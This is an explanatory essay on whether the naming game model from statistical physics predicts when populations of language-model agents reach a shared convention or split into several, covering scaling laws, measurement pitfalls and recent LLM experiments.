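# Does the naming game predict when populations of AI agents split into incompatible conventions?

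## The naming game and how language models play it

The naming game is a model from statistical physics of how a population comes to share a word for something without anyone in charge. Agents meet in pairs, try words out on each other, and update their memories according to whether the exchange worked, without ever seeing the whole population. The word represents any convention, such as a greeting or the side of the road to drive on, where several options would work equally well but each works only if others choose it too. A population has reached consensus when every agent uses the same convention.

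For most of the naming game's history, each agent was a few lines of code. Since 2024 researchers have also used language models as agents. These are the programs behind chatbots, which read a text (the prompt) and produce a likely continuation. Some of these populations settle on one convention and others keep several. It would be useful to predict which will happen from the older model, but the language models play by different rules, so the comparison is less direct than the shared name suggests.

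### The minimal game

Baronchelli (2017), in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game*, sets out the standard version. There are N agents and one object that needs a name. Each agent has an inventory, the set of words it currently holds for that object, and every inventory starts empty. At each step chance picks two agents and makes one of them the speaker and the other the hearer. Then:

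1. The speaker draws a word at random from its inventory and passes it to the hearer. A speaker with an empty inventory invents a new word.
2. If the hearer already holds the word, the interaction is a success, and both agents delete every other word they hold.
3. If the hearer does not hold the word, the interaction is a failure, and the hearer adds the word to its inventory.

Here is a short run with three agents, A, B and C, and two invented words.

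| Interaction | What happens | A holds | B holds | C holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A invents *wabo* and passes it to B: failure | wabo | wabo | nothing |
| 2 | C invents *tilu* and passes it to B: failure | wabo | wabo, tilu | tilu |
| 3 | B draws *wabo* and passes it to C: failure | wabo | wabo, tilu | tilu, wabo |
| 4 | C draws *wabo* and passes it to A: success | wabo | wabo, tilu | wabo |
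| 5 | A passes *wabo* to B: success | wabo | wabo | wabo |

After the fifth interaction, every agent has only the word *wabo*, so every further meeting succeeds and nothing can change. *Wabo* won by chance: at the fourth interaction C held both words, and if C had met B and drawn *tilu*, both would have deleted *wabo*, leaving A as the only agent with it.

In a large population, the same sequence takes longer and has three phases. Baronchelli tracks them with three quantities: the total number of words in all inventories, the number of different words, and the chance that an interaction succeeds.

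In the first phase, invention, most inventories are empty, so most speakers have to make up a word. An agent can invent a word only in its first interaction, and only if it is the speaker, which is an even chance. A population of N agents therefore produces about N/2 different words, and no new words appear after that.

In the second phase, spread, agents keep adding existing words to their inventories after failed interactions. The number of different words stays flat while the total across all inventories grows. In the small run above, the total peaks at five words after the third interaction. Inventories begin to overlap, and successes, rare at first, become more common.

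The population converges once successes delete words faster than failures add them. A widely held word has an advantage because the hearer is more likely to know it, and each success with it removes rarer words from both the speaker's and the hearer's inventories. Eventually the chance of success rises to one and only a single word remains.

The naming game relies on several simplifying assumptions. The supply of possible words is so large that no two agents invent the same one, which rules out homonyms. Words for one object therefore never interfere with words for another, so the game can be studied with a single object without losing anything. The hearer always knows which object the speaker means, since the speaker can point to it after a failure. An agent's inventory can hold any number of words. Agents also don't track how often a word has succeeded, so a word that has worked ten times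 has no more weight than one just added.

That last simplification deliberately departed from the original game, which the AI researcher Luc Steels devised. He wanted to show that a vocabulary could organise itself, against the view that language rests on an innate grammar. *A Self-Organizing Spatial Vocabulary* (Steels, 1995) placed simulated agents on a grid and had randomly chosen pairs hold short dialogues, from which they developed names for one another and for relations such as "left" and "behind". Each agent kept a record of how well each word had done over a handful of conversations, and was less likely to change a word with a better record.

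In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2006), Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, including Steels, replaced the records with the add-and-delete rule. They wanted to know how little an agent needs for a population to agree, and to have a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Baronchelli later conceded that weighted words look more psychologically realistic, but argued that the collective behaviour does not depend on them.

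### The version language models play

The language-model game is based on an experiment with people. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) showed two participants a picture of a face and had them name it at the same time. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each then saw the other's choice and moved on to another partner. This design removes the roles of speaker and hearer, since both players choose a name before seeing the other's. Participants could use any name they liked and did not know how large the group was.

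In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play this game. All agents in a population are the same model and differ only in the history in their prompts. For each interaction, a program draws two agents and queries the model once for each. Both agents choose from the same fixed list, which consists of ten letters in the main set-up. If their choices match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The program then adds both choices to both agents' histories. A prompt lists only the agent's last H interactions, where H is the memory window, and the study mostly used H = 5.

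With a list of two letters and three past interactions, their prompt runs roughly like this:

> Player 1 and Player 2 are partners in a 100-round game. In each round, both choose a letter, J or F, at the same time. Each player gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. Each wants the highest total it can get, given what the other does. In round 1, Player 1 chose F and Player 2 chose J (−50). In round 2, both chose J (+100). In round 3, Player 1 chose J and Player 2 chose F (−50). It is now round 4, and Player 1 has 0 points. Which letter should Player 1 choose? Work through the history step by step. Give the letter first, then the reason.

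A model reading this text would take Player 2 for one partner with a consistent character, though the three choices may well have come from three different agents. The prompt states only one aim for the agent, its own score. Flint Ashery and colleagues deliberately left out any mention of the population so that nothing in the prompt would push towards a group-wide agreement.

Other details guard against known weaknesses of language models. The program shuffles the list of letters every time, because models can favour an option for its position. It supplies the running score because models of that generation were poor at arithmetic. The model gives its letter before its reason, so that the explanation cannot influence the choice. The model also advises Player 1 instead of playing the game itself. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM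 multi-agent systems*, adopted this framing to avoid triggering the models' safety training.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) kept the payoffs but changed the wording to address the model directly as a player. They told it that each round pairs it with "another agent" and asked which letter was most likely to succeed next.

They also give a sample history that illustrates the contrast with the minimal game. The agent first chose M while its partner chose Y, and failed. It then matched a partner on P. Finally, it chose P while its partner chose J, and failed again.

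An agent in the minimal game with a similar history would keep only P after the success. It would drop M and Y, and would use them again only if another agent reintroduced them. If it had been the speaker in the failure that followed, it would still hold only P, so its next word would be P. If it had been the hearer, it would hold P and J and choose between them with equal probability.

The language-model agent has no inventory, and M and Y remain in its prompt after its success on P. The agent may choose P because P worked, J because the latest partner used it, or a letter that appears nowhere in its history, since it can choose from the whole list every time. It forgets the oldest interaction first. With a window of three, the next interaction will push out the exchange of M and Y, and would do so even if that exchange had succeeded.

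Flint and colleagues formalize an agent's memory as a sequence of pairs, each containing the agent's own word and its partner's word from one interaction. Once the memory is full, each new pair pushes out the oldest. This update is the same after a match or a mismatch, so any response to success or failure must come from how the model's word choice depends on the list. They define the agent's policy as the probability that the model chooses each word, given what its memory contains. In the minimal game, by contrast, the response to success and failure is built into the update rule, and agents choose words at random.

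Researchers can measure a policy because a language model assigns a score to every possible next piece of text, and the scores for the allowed words can be converted into probabilities. With two words, a remembered interaction can take four forms (two choices for the agent, two for the partner), so a window of five interactions allows 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories, including those not yet full. Flint and colleagues stored the probabilities for all 1,365 in a table and used it to run large simulations without querying the model again. In the two-word minimal game, by contrast, an agent that has had its first interaction can be in only three conditions, holding one word, the other, or both.

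The fixed list also nearly eliminates the invention phase at the start of the game. Agents pick letters from the list instead of inventing words, and because the list is shorter than the population, several can start with the same letter by chance. Flint Ashery and colleagues give the minimal game the same short list when they compare it with the language models' version, so this difference doesn't affect the comparison. They can also build in a preference by letting an agent that holds both words pick one more often than the other. That preference stays the same throughout the run, whereas a language model's preference can change with every line of its history.

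The variant in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) stays much closer to the original. It keeps the speaker, the hearer, the inventories and the deletion rule, and uses the language model for a single step. The model is shown the hearer's inventory and the proposed word and asked whether to add the word, which replaces looking the word up in the inventory. A "yes" counts as a success and triggers the deletions, even when the word was not in the inventory, and a "no" counts as a failure.

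### Interactions, population rounds and random pairing

The basic unit of time is the interaction, one meeting of two agents. 1,000 interactions give ten agents many meetings each but leave most of 100,000 agents with none, so researchers often compare populations of different sizes using population rounds. One population round is N interactions in a population of N agents. Converting interactions to population rounds means dividing by N, so a time that grows as N² in interactions grows as N in population rounds.

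Each interaction involves two agents, so an agent takes part in two interactions per population round on average, which follows from a formula in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026). An agent with a memory window of five therefore replaces its entire memory about every two and a half population rounds. But participation varies, and with 24 agents and partners drawn at random, about one agent in eight sits out any population round.

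The word "round" can be confusing in this literature. In the prompt above, it means one interaction of one agent. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also use it for a single interaction, and call 16 of them, in a population of 16, a "population cycle". They say each agent plays once per cycle on average, but each interaction involves two agents, so the correct average is two. Their runs of 1,600 interactions last 100 population rounds. Passaro and colleagues allow up to 100,000 population rounds in populations of up to 100,000 agents, or up to ten billion interactions.

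The rule for pairing agents is a separate choice, and it determines which partners appear in an agent's history. Under random pairing, which many papers call a well-mixed population, each interaction joins two agents drawn uniformly from the whole population. Baronchelli and colleagues assumed random pairing in 2006, and Flint Ashery and colleagues kept it for their language models. In a population of 24, the five lines in an agent's prompt come from five different partners about 63% of the time, and in a population of 10,000 they almost always do. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert give each of their 16 agents three fixed neighbours, so any history of more than three lines must repeat a partner.

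## What fragmentation means and what predicting it would require

Populations that have not reached consensus can be in quite different conditions, and researchers do not name these conditions consistently. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) calls two surviving states polarization and more than two fragmentation. In the wider sense, fragmentation means that more than one convention survives. For prediction, the number of surviving conventions matters less than whether and where agents are still changing their conventions.

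### Three ways to stay divided

Frozen camps are groups that each hold a different convention and no longer change. The minimal naming game cannot produce them in a connected population, because wherever a link joins an agent that holds only A to one that holds only B, the two will eventually interact and fail to agree, and the hearer will add the speaker's word to its inventory. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues make the same point in *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* about a more general version of the game, where consensus is the only state in which nothing changes. They contrast it with the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of culture, in which agents influence each other only if they already share some trait, so groups with nothing in common can remain different permanently.

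Language-model agents can come close to freezing because a failed meeting need not change what they do next. Suppose an agent has two neighbours in its own camp and one in the other, and it picks whatever its recent partners chose most often. About a third of its meetings fail, yet it usually keeps using the same word. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that this kind of rule, called fictitious play, described their agents' choices better than a rule based on the agents' own past payoffs. Since models usually pick their answers with some randomness, a camp of them is rarely frozen in the strict sense. In practice, "frozen" means that no agent switches permanently in a very long run.

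In active coexistence, individual agents keep switching while the share of each convention stays roughly steady. This happens in the model of Baronchelli and colleagues when agents too often keep their other words after a successful interaction. With two words, agents keep moving between holding A, holding B and holding both, and the sizes of these three groups fluctuate around fixed averages. The wording in some papers can hide this switching. Passaro and colleagues write that large populations of Meta's Llama 3.1 "freeze in a mixed state" for two pairs of words, but Flint and colleagues, who first reported these cases, describe the mixed states as changing over time, which points to active coexistence.

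In slow coarsening, several conventions survive only because the population has not had time to reach consensus. Neighbours agree early and form patches, which then merge as the boundaries between them, called domain walls, shift. Castellano and colleagues illustrate this with the Ising model of magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours. In that model, the typical width of a patch grows as the square root of time, so a grid twice as wide, with four times as many atoms, takes about four times as long to order.

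Fragmentation also has a trivial case, in which a population contains groups with no links between them. These groups can settle on different words because their members never interact. A map of the links is enough to predict this, without a theory of conventions.

### Telling them apart

A snapshot of 100 agents, half using A and half using B, could come from any of these cases. Following individual agents, running the simulation for longer, and enlarging the population help to tell them apart.

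| Condition | Individual agents | Longer run | Larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camps | keep their convention | changes nothing | leaves room for more camps |
| No links between parts | settle within their own part | changes nothing | changes nothing unless it adds links |
| Active coexistence | keep switching everywhere | leaves shares steady until a chance swing ends it | makes such a swing much rarer |
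| Slow coarsening | switch mostly along domain walls | reduces the number of conventions | lengthens the wait moderately |

Researchers often have to stop a run before it is clear whether the agents will ever reach consensus. De Nobili and colleagues ran 150 copies of Microsoft's phi3 model, and at the lowest randomness setting the agents still held about 30 words each on average when the simulation ended after 175,000 interactions, or about 1,170 population rounds. That result doesn't show whether they would have agreed eventually. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert run their simulations for 100 population rounds and treat a run as settled once its number of conventions stays close to the average for its last 50 interactions. A population whose conventions were still merging very slowly could meet that criterion.

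Running longer can also mislead in the other direction, because active coexistence ends in a small population. The shares of the two words fluctuate, and a large chance swing can eventually produce consensus on one of them. Passaro and colleagues measured the time to consensus for Llama agents choosing between "more" and "less" under random pairing. It averaged about 955 population rounds with 100 agents and 188,700 with 200. Doubling the population multiplied the time by nearly 200, whereas in the Ising grid it would roughly double the time. With 1,000 agents or more, no run reached consensus within 100,000 population rounds.

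Any test of the naming game's predictions has to vary population size. Castellano and colleagues point out that a sharp line between order and disorder exists only in an infinitely large system, and they recommend studying how behavior changes with the number of agents. Consensus in a small population is weak evidence that a large one would also reach it.

A steady even split could come from agents that never switch or from agents that switch all the time, so telling frozen camps from active coexistence requires a record of each agent's choices. One test is to compare each agent's word with its word many population rounds later. In frozen camps nearly all agents will have the same word, while in active coexistence with an even split only about half will, once enough time has passed that an agent's current word no longer depends on its earlier one.

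### Why successful meetings are a poor measure

The simplest measure is how often two agents who meet choose the same word. This success rate can be high even in a divided population. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks have 16 agents with three neighbours each, which makes 24 links, and each interaction uses a random link. If the population splits into two camps of eight with 2 links between them, meetings on the other 22 links always succeed. The success rate is then 22/24, or about 92%, although two conventions survive.

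If every agent keeps its word but pairing becomes random, each agent has 15 possible partners, 7 of them in its own camp, so the success rate falls to 7/15, or about 47%. Because the success rate depends on who meets whom, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert count surviving conventions separately from successful meetings, and they found a gap between the two. Another common measure, the share of neighbouring pairs that disagree, has the same weakness. Under the original pairing it would be 8%, close to the zero that means consensus, even though the population is split.

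The weakness matters because some studies use the success rate to decide when a run has reached consensus. Flint and colleagues require at least 98% of the last 3N interactions to succeed. This is a strict test under random pairing, because if each agent sticks to one word, about 99% of them must share it.

Passaro and colleagues apply the same 98% threshold to networks, where it is reliable only if the network has no tightly knit parts. Their second-largest populations have 10,000 agents with four neighbours each, which makes 20,000 links, so the test can record consensus while up to 400 links join agents that disagree. They built these networks at random, which leaves few short loops, so a camp of about 200 agents would have some 400 links to the rest of the population. The test could therefore miss a dissenting camp of about 2% of the population, but is unlikely to miss a larger one. In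 a network made of two equal, dense clusters, fewer than 400 links might join the clusters, and the test would then record consensus even if each cluster had settled on a different convention.

Other criteria avoid this problem. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures adoption directly and requires one word to account for more than 98% of choices over three population rounds. De Nobili and colleagues use a stricter criterion. They wait until only one word remains in all the inventories, so a single dissenting agent can delay consensus.

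### The argument for consensus

The naming game's prediction for a well-mixed population rests on four premises:

1. Chance draws both partners uniformly from the whole population.
2. The two partners' memories are statistically independent.
3. Agents who agree drop every rival word.
4. Agents treat all words alike.

Therefore the population reaches consensus.

If one of these premises is false, consensus is no longer guaranteed, but the population may still reach it. What happens depends on which premise is false.

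Mean-field theory, which tracks the shares of agents in each state, assumes both uniform partners and independent memories. Suppose 60% of agents would currently choose A. The theory puts the chance that both partners choose A at 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. Using 60% for each partner assumes that both are drawn uniformly from the population. Multiplying the two numbers assumes independence, meaning that knowing one partner's choice doesn't help predict the other's.

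Partners are no longer chosen uniformly when some agents interact more often than others. In one of Passaro and colleagues' networks, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 55 links on average, and the least-connected half have about 4. Each interaction uses a randomly chosen link, so agents in the first group take part in over twelve times as many interactions on average as those in the second. Their words get more exposure, which could change how quickly the population reaches consensus or which word wins. But this alone doesn't clearly explain why a population would stay split into camps.

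Fixed links also undermine independence. Neighbours meet repeatedly and record each other's choices, so their memories grow alike. In the example with two camps of eight, the chance of a match is 92%, compared with 50% under independence. Rival conventions can then survive because their users seldom meet. Passaro and colleagues call independence an approximation on fixed networks and show that it becomes exact if all links are redrawn before every interaction. If every agent has the same number of links, redrawing them also makes all partners equally likely, and the equations become those for random pairing. Otherwise, it restores independence but some agents remain more likely to be partners than others.

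Even under random pairing, independence is only approximate in a small population. With 24 agents and a memory window of five, about one meeting in five is with a partner who already appears in the agent's history.

In the naming game, a successful meeting reduces disagreement because both agents drop rival words. Baronchelli and colleagues relax this rule with a commitment probability, β, the chance that two agents who succeed drop all other words. At β = 1 their model is the naming game. At β = 0 no agent ever drops a word, so every agent ends up holding all of them. Consensus gives way to active coexistence at some value in between. Language models with a memory window keep rival words in the prompt, so they behave as though they had dropped those words only if they choose the successful word almost every time after a success.

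The premise that all words are alike often fails for language models too, but populations can still reach consensus. Flint Ashery and colleagues had populations choose between two options. M beat Q in all 40 runs, and X beat Y and Alice beat Bob just as consistently. Only F against J was close, with F winning 24 of 40. In their minimal game with a built-in preference, populations agreed faster when the preference was stronger. Even two unconnected groups would agree if they shared a strong enough preference. Both would choose M over Q, but they would match only about half the time on F and J.

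A preference that changes with an agent's history is a greater threat to consensus. If a model became less likely to choose A as A filled its memory, a population close to consensus on A would drift away from it. If the same were true of B, the population could not stay in consensus on either word, even if agents were paired at random and had independent memories.

Giving agents memory does not by itself change who meets whom. The program draws partners without using their histories, so pairing stays equally uniform when the memory window is longer. Memory can, however, keep rival words available to an agent after a success, or change which word the model prefers. On a fixed network, it can also make the similarity between neighbours last longer. An explanation of fragmentation that relies on memory therefore needs to specify which premise memory makes false.

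### Three strengths of prediction

The weakest useful prediction is whether a population will fragment at all. Passaro and colleagues tested four models on eleven word pairs each, or 44 combinations, in populations of 1,000 agents or more. In 42 of them, every run reached consensus on every network. Someone who always forecast consensus would have been right in those 42 cases without any theory. To improve on that, a theory must identify the other two beforehand, from the model's policy and the pairing rule, without wrongly predicting fragmentation in the rest.

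A stronger prediction also specifies a population size or a time. For "more" and "less", the naming game would have to predict that 100 Llama agents typically agree within about a thousand population rounds and that 200 agents take vastly longer. Size also affects how predictable the winning word is. Flint and colleagues found that the same word always wins in populations that reach consensus and are large enough, but the size required ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair.

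The strongest prediction would specify which conventions survive and, if there are frozen camps, which agents hold each one. The minimal game with equal words cannot predict this, because the winner is random. Measuring the agents' preference between the words makes the prediction possible, but sometimes the network matters too. When 1,000 agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between "he" and "she", "she" won 95% of runs under random pairing, while "he" won 71% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Among the 42 combinations that always reached consensus, the usual winner depended on the network only for this pair and for "tall" against "short", both with GPT-4o.

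## Why random pairing leads to consensus, and how long it takes

In any finite, connected population, the minimal naming game eventually reaches consensus. The proof is short, but it gives no useful estimate of how long consensus takes. Estimating the time requires a separate argument, and the result depends heavily on how many words are in use.

### Why the game must end in consensus

Baronchelli and colleagues published the model in 2006 with a proof that random pairing leads to consensus. A population can't leave consensus once it gets there, because every later meeting succeeds and the agents have no words to add or delete.

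Consensus is also reachable from every other state. Suppose an agent that holds the word A happens to say it twice to each of the other N − 1 agents. At the first meeting, the hearer either knows A or adds it, so the second meeting succeeds and leaves the hearer with only A. After these 2(N − 1) interactions, every agent holds only A.

Random pairing will very rarely produce this exact sequence, but its probability is never zero. Let p be its lowest probability from any starting state. The chance that the population is still divided after 2(N − 1) interactions is then at most 1 − p. After k stretches of that length, the chance is at most (1 − p)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

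The same reasoning works when agents can talk only to their neighbours on a network. The first agent says A twice to a neighbour, which then holds only A and can do the same with a neighbour of its own, until the word has reached everyone. *The naming game on the complete graph* (Foxall, 2018) states the result for any finite connected network.

The unmodified game therefore predicts a delay in reaching consensus, sometimes a long one, but never permanent fragmentation. On a square grid of N agents, the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N², according to *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*. *Non equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* reports that agents always agreed except on some networks made of distinct communities, where they could stay divided for a long time.

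The proof shows that consensus must come eventually, which is of little use without knowing how long it takes. With 100 agents, each of the 198 interactions in the sequence needs one particular speaker and hearer out of 9,900 possible ordered pairs. Even if the first speaker starts with a single word, the probability of the whole sequence is 1 divided by a number with about 790 digits. The proof would also hold if agents who agreed dropped their other words only one time in a hundred, because the sequence could still happen. Yet a large population of such agents would stay in active coexistence for longer than anyone could run it.

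### Where the 3/2 law comes from

Under random pairing, the number of interactions needed to reach consensus grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. Physicists call this the 3/2 law, and most of it can be derived by counting the words the agents hold in memory.

The N/2 or so different words all exist after a number of interactions proportional to N. The total across all inventories peaks much later, when successes delete words as fast as failures add them. Suppose that each agent holds k words at that point and that all N/2 words are equally common. Then:

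1. The hearer knows the speaker's word with probability k ÷ (N/2), or 2k/N.
2. A failure adds one word to the total. A success deletes about 2k, since both agents drop everything but the word they agreed on.
3. Nearly all interactions still fail, so the average gain is about 1 word per interaction. The average loss is 2k/N × 2k, or 4k²/N.
4. Gains equal losses when 4k² = N, which makes k about half the square root of N.

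With 10,000 agents, this estimate of half of √N gives about 50 words each. The factor of one half is unreliable because real inventories overlap in ways the calculation ignores, but simulations confirm that the number of words per agent grows as √N. The total across the population therefore grows as N × √N, or N^1.5. Each failure adds only one word, so the number of interactions needed to reach that total also grows as N^1.5.

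*In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) extends the argument from this peak to consensus. An agent with many words can drop the extra ones only in a successful interaction, so every agent has to succeed at least once before consensus. A given agent takes part in an interaction with probability about 1/N, and around the peak an interaction succeeds with probability about 1/√N. The agent therefore waits about N^1.5 interactions for its first success.

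Waiting for the last agent to have its first success adds a factor of log N, which simulations haven't been able to detect. The paper calls this part of the argument naive, because one success per agent is necessary for consensus but doesn't guarantee it. Its simulations do support the argument, since in a run with 100,000 agents, some had their first success only shortly before consensus.

In one of their runs with 10,000 agents, the total number of words peaked after 620,000 interactions (62 population rounds), and the agents reached consensus after 1.3 million (130 population rounds). The law becomes √N when time is measured in population rounds, so a population four times as large needs eight times as many interactions but only twice as many rounds.

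The law describes averages, and single runs vary a lot. With 1,000 agents, the time when the total peaked in a particular run barely helped predict when that run would reach consensus. The relative spread of consensus times also stayed almost constant as populations grew, so consensus time isn't clearly more predictable in a large population than in a small one.

Foxall proved that, starting from empty inventories, consensus takes at least n^(1/2 − o(1)) time, where n is the number of agents and the unit of time is roughly a population round. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so for any power below one half, such as 0.49, the time exceeds n to that power once the population is large enough. This rules out consensus in much less than √n time. There is no matching upper bound for the whole game, so the claim that consensus takes no longer than about √n still rests on simulations and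 the argument above.

### How one word wins, and why the end is abrupt

The rules treat all words alike, so any of them could win. Words differ only in when an agent invented them. In 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents, Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels found that a word's chance of winning fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 150 interactions that passed before an agent invented it. But a population can agree without any word having a head start, since one word still took over when every agent began with a different one.

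Chance differences are enough to produce consensus because a widely held word's advantage grows as agents use it. Each time two agents succeed with it, they discard their other words and say only that one when they speak. Physicists call this symmetry breaking because the population settles on one word even though the rules favour none.

Just before consensus, nearly every agent has the leading word in its inventory, often among several others. Almost any hearer will recognize it, so each time an agent says it, the speaker's and hearer's inventories are both likely to shrink to that word. The success rate then rises sharply. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) contrasts this with the Moran process, a model of simple copying, in which the alternatives disappear gradually.

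The jump also becomes sharper, relative to the length of the run, as the population grows. The number of interactions it takes grows as N^1.25, while the number for the whole game grows as N^1.5. In a population 10,000 times larger, the jump takes more interactions, but its share of the run is a tenth as large.

A slow population is easy to mistake for a divided one. In the run with 10,000 agents, the total number of words peaked almost halfway to consensus. According to a formula Baronchelli and colleagues fitted in 2006, only about 2% of interactions succeed at that stage. Someone who stopped the run there would find thousands of words in use and little sign that agreement was coming.

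### Why two words are much faster

The 3/2 law depends on inventories filling up with words. In a game that starts with two words, no agent can hold more than two, and a sizeable share of interactions succeed almost from the start. If we replace the 1/√N success rate in the argument above with a constant, consensus takes on the order of N log N interactions, or log N population rounds.

A short calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. Let a be the share of agents that hold only A, b the share that hold only B, and m the share that hold both. In the equations of Baronchelli and colleagues from 2008, a changes per population round at the rate

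−ab + am + m²

The first term covers agents with only A that hear B and add it. The second is the net gain from meetings between an agent with only A and an agent with both. The third covers two agents with both words that agree on A. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped. Subtracting it from the equation for a shows that the lead, a − b, changes at the rate m(a − b). The word that is ahead therefore extends its lead, and for a given m it does so faster when the lead is larger.

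In an exact tie, about 38% of agents would end up with only A, 38% with only B and 24% with both. (The 2008 paper prints 18% instead of 38%, but then the three shares would add up to only 60%.) A real population of N agents doesn't stay there, because chance soon gives one word a lead of around √N agents.

With m at 0.24, that lead takes about 2.1 ln N population rounds to grow until it covers much of the population, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number of agents still using the losing word then falls by a factor of roughly 2.7 each population round, so removing the last of them takes about another ln N rounds, for a total of about 3.1 ln N. Foxall proved that once only two words remain, the time to consensus is at most a constant times ln N, so the upper limit in this case doesn't depend on simulations.

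Zhang, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Social Influencing and Associated Random Walk Models*, also found that the time to consensus grows logarithmically with N, in a variant where only the listener deletes words after a success. They compared it with the voter model, in which the listener copies the speaker. In that model, a leading opinion is equally likely to gain or lose support at the next step, so the population reaches consensus by chance, and the time grows in proportion to N.

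The table gives approximate times in population rounds. The column for many words is rough because its constant comes from the single run with 10,000 agents.

| Agents | Naming game, many words (1.3√N) | Naming game, two words (3.1 ln N) | Voter model, two opinions (0.69N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 14 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 130 | 29 | 6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300 | 43 | 690,000 |

The two versions of the naming game take about the same time to reach consensus with 100 agents, but with a million agents, the version with many words takes about 30 times longer.

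Language-model agents usually choose from a short list, so Flint and colleagues compared theirs with a two-word version of the minimal game. If language models choosing between two words agreed in much less than √N population rounds, that would not show that they coordinate better than the classical agents, which are just as fast with two words.

The slow cases depart sharply from the logarithmic law, which predicts that doubling the population from 100 to 200 agents adds only about two population rounds. In the Llama runs by Passaro and colleagues with "more" and "less", that doubling made consensus take nearly 200 times as long.

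When agents choose from a fixed list of ten letters, the time to consensus should grow with population size more as it does with two words than as it does when agents invent their own. Pickering, Szymanski and Lim (2015), in *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities*, estimated that a population of N agents starting with K equally common words reaches consensus in a time proportional to ln N × ln K. With K fixed at ten, this time grows only as the logarithm of N.

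### How to measure a scaling exponent

To measure a scaling exponent, researchers run the game many times at several population sizes N and take the average or median time to consensus at each size. They plot the logarithm of that time against the logarithm of N. If the time is proportional to a power of N, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Under the 3/2 law, ten times as many agents need about 32 times as many interactions. Baronchelli gives the measured exponent as 1.5 ± 0.1.

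Errors in the measured times distort the slope less when the population sizes span a wider range. Suppose the time is 10% too low at the smallest size and 10% too high at the largest, and the true exponent is 1.5. A line through those two points gives an exponent of about 1.53 if the largest population is 1,000 times the smallest, but about 1.68 if it is only three times the smallest.

De Nobili and colleagues tested populations of only 50 to 150 agents because each interaction required a call to a language model. They warn that their exponents describe only those sizes, and that finding the long-run value would require populations at least ten times larger. Some runs also ended before consensus, so they give only a minimum time to reach it. If such runs are more common in larger populations, the fitted exponent will be too low.

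More runs would reduce the random error, but the wrong formula can still seem to fit if the population sizes cover only a narrow range. Data that followed N ln N exactly would look like a power law with an exponent of about 1.23 between 50 and 150 agents, and the apparent exponent would fall towards 1 as the population grew. Someone expecting the 3/2 law might report a new kind of behaviour when the agents were just playing the two-word game.

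An exponent can also change with population size for other reasons. *Consequence of reputation in an open-ended Naming Game* (2008) studied a version in which agents have reputations. In small populations, the time to consensus grew with an exponent just under 1.2, while the time to the peak in total words grew with an exponent of 1.5. Consensus can't come before the peak, so above a certain population size the time to consensus grew at the steeper rate too.

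A curve can fit simulations well and still have the wrong growth law. Pickering and colleagues applied their estimate to populations in which every agent starts with a different word (K = N). The time should then grow roughly as the square of ln N, and their curve matched the average of 50 simulations at each population size. But any power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than √N, which is hard to reconcile with Foxall's lower bound. From 1,000 agents to a million, the fitted curve rises about 3.5-fold, while √N rises about 32-fold. Foxall's agents start with empty inventories and invent about N/2 words, but there is no obvious reason why starting with N words would make agreement easier.

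A scaling law also can't give the time to consensus for a particular population size, because it leaves out the constant that multiplies the growth term. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert justified stopping their 16-agent runs after 1,600 interactions by citing earlier work in which the time grew as N^1.4. For 16 agents, N^1.4 is about 49, so 1,600 interactions would be more than enough if the constant were close to 1. But the agents in the earlier work deleted rival words after every success, and agents that choose by reading a list of past interactions could have a much larger constant or follow a different law.

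## Whether language-model agents paired at random reach consensus

Small populations of language-model agents usually reach consensus under random pairing. The main evidence is an experiment that Flint Ashery and colleagues published in May 2025. They tested three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1, in versions with about 70 billion parameters) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the main set-up, 24 agents chose from ten letters with a memory window of five, and each model had 20 to 40 runs.

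Matches were rare at first. In one Llama 3.1 run, several letters were about equally common for a while, and then one quickly took over. Populations of every model except Llama 2 shared a convention by population round 15, when each agent had played about 30 times. Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, was the only one that often miscounted past choices when the researchers quizzed the models on their prompts.

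When agents could choose only between the letters Q and M, all 160 runs (40 per model) ended in consensus. This is good evidence that fragmentation is rare in this setting, but with only 40 runs per model, the failure rate for any one model could still be as high as about 7%.

The researchers also tried up to 200 agents and up to 26 letters, but only with Llama 3. Those populations also reached consensus, and the larger ones needed a similar number of population rounds. For a fixed list of words, the naming game predicts that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of population size, so going from 24 to 200 agents should increase it by about two thirds. Under the 3/2 law, it would nearly triple. The result fits the logarithm better, but the range of sizes is too narrow to establish a scaling law.

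### Similar curves from different behaviour

Flint Ashery and colleagues compared these runs with 10,000 runs of the minimal naming game under the same constraints. They plotted the success rate over time and concluded that the naming game captures the language models' dynamics. The comparison is a fairly weak test, because many models in which agents copy popular words would also produce a success rate that starts low, climbs steeply and levels off near 100%.

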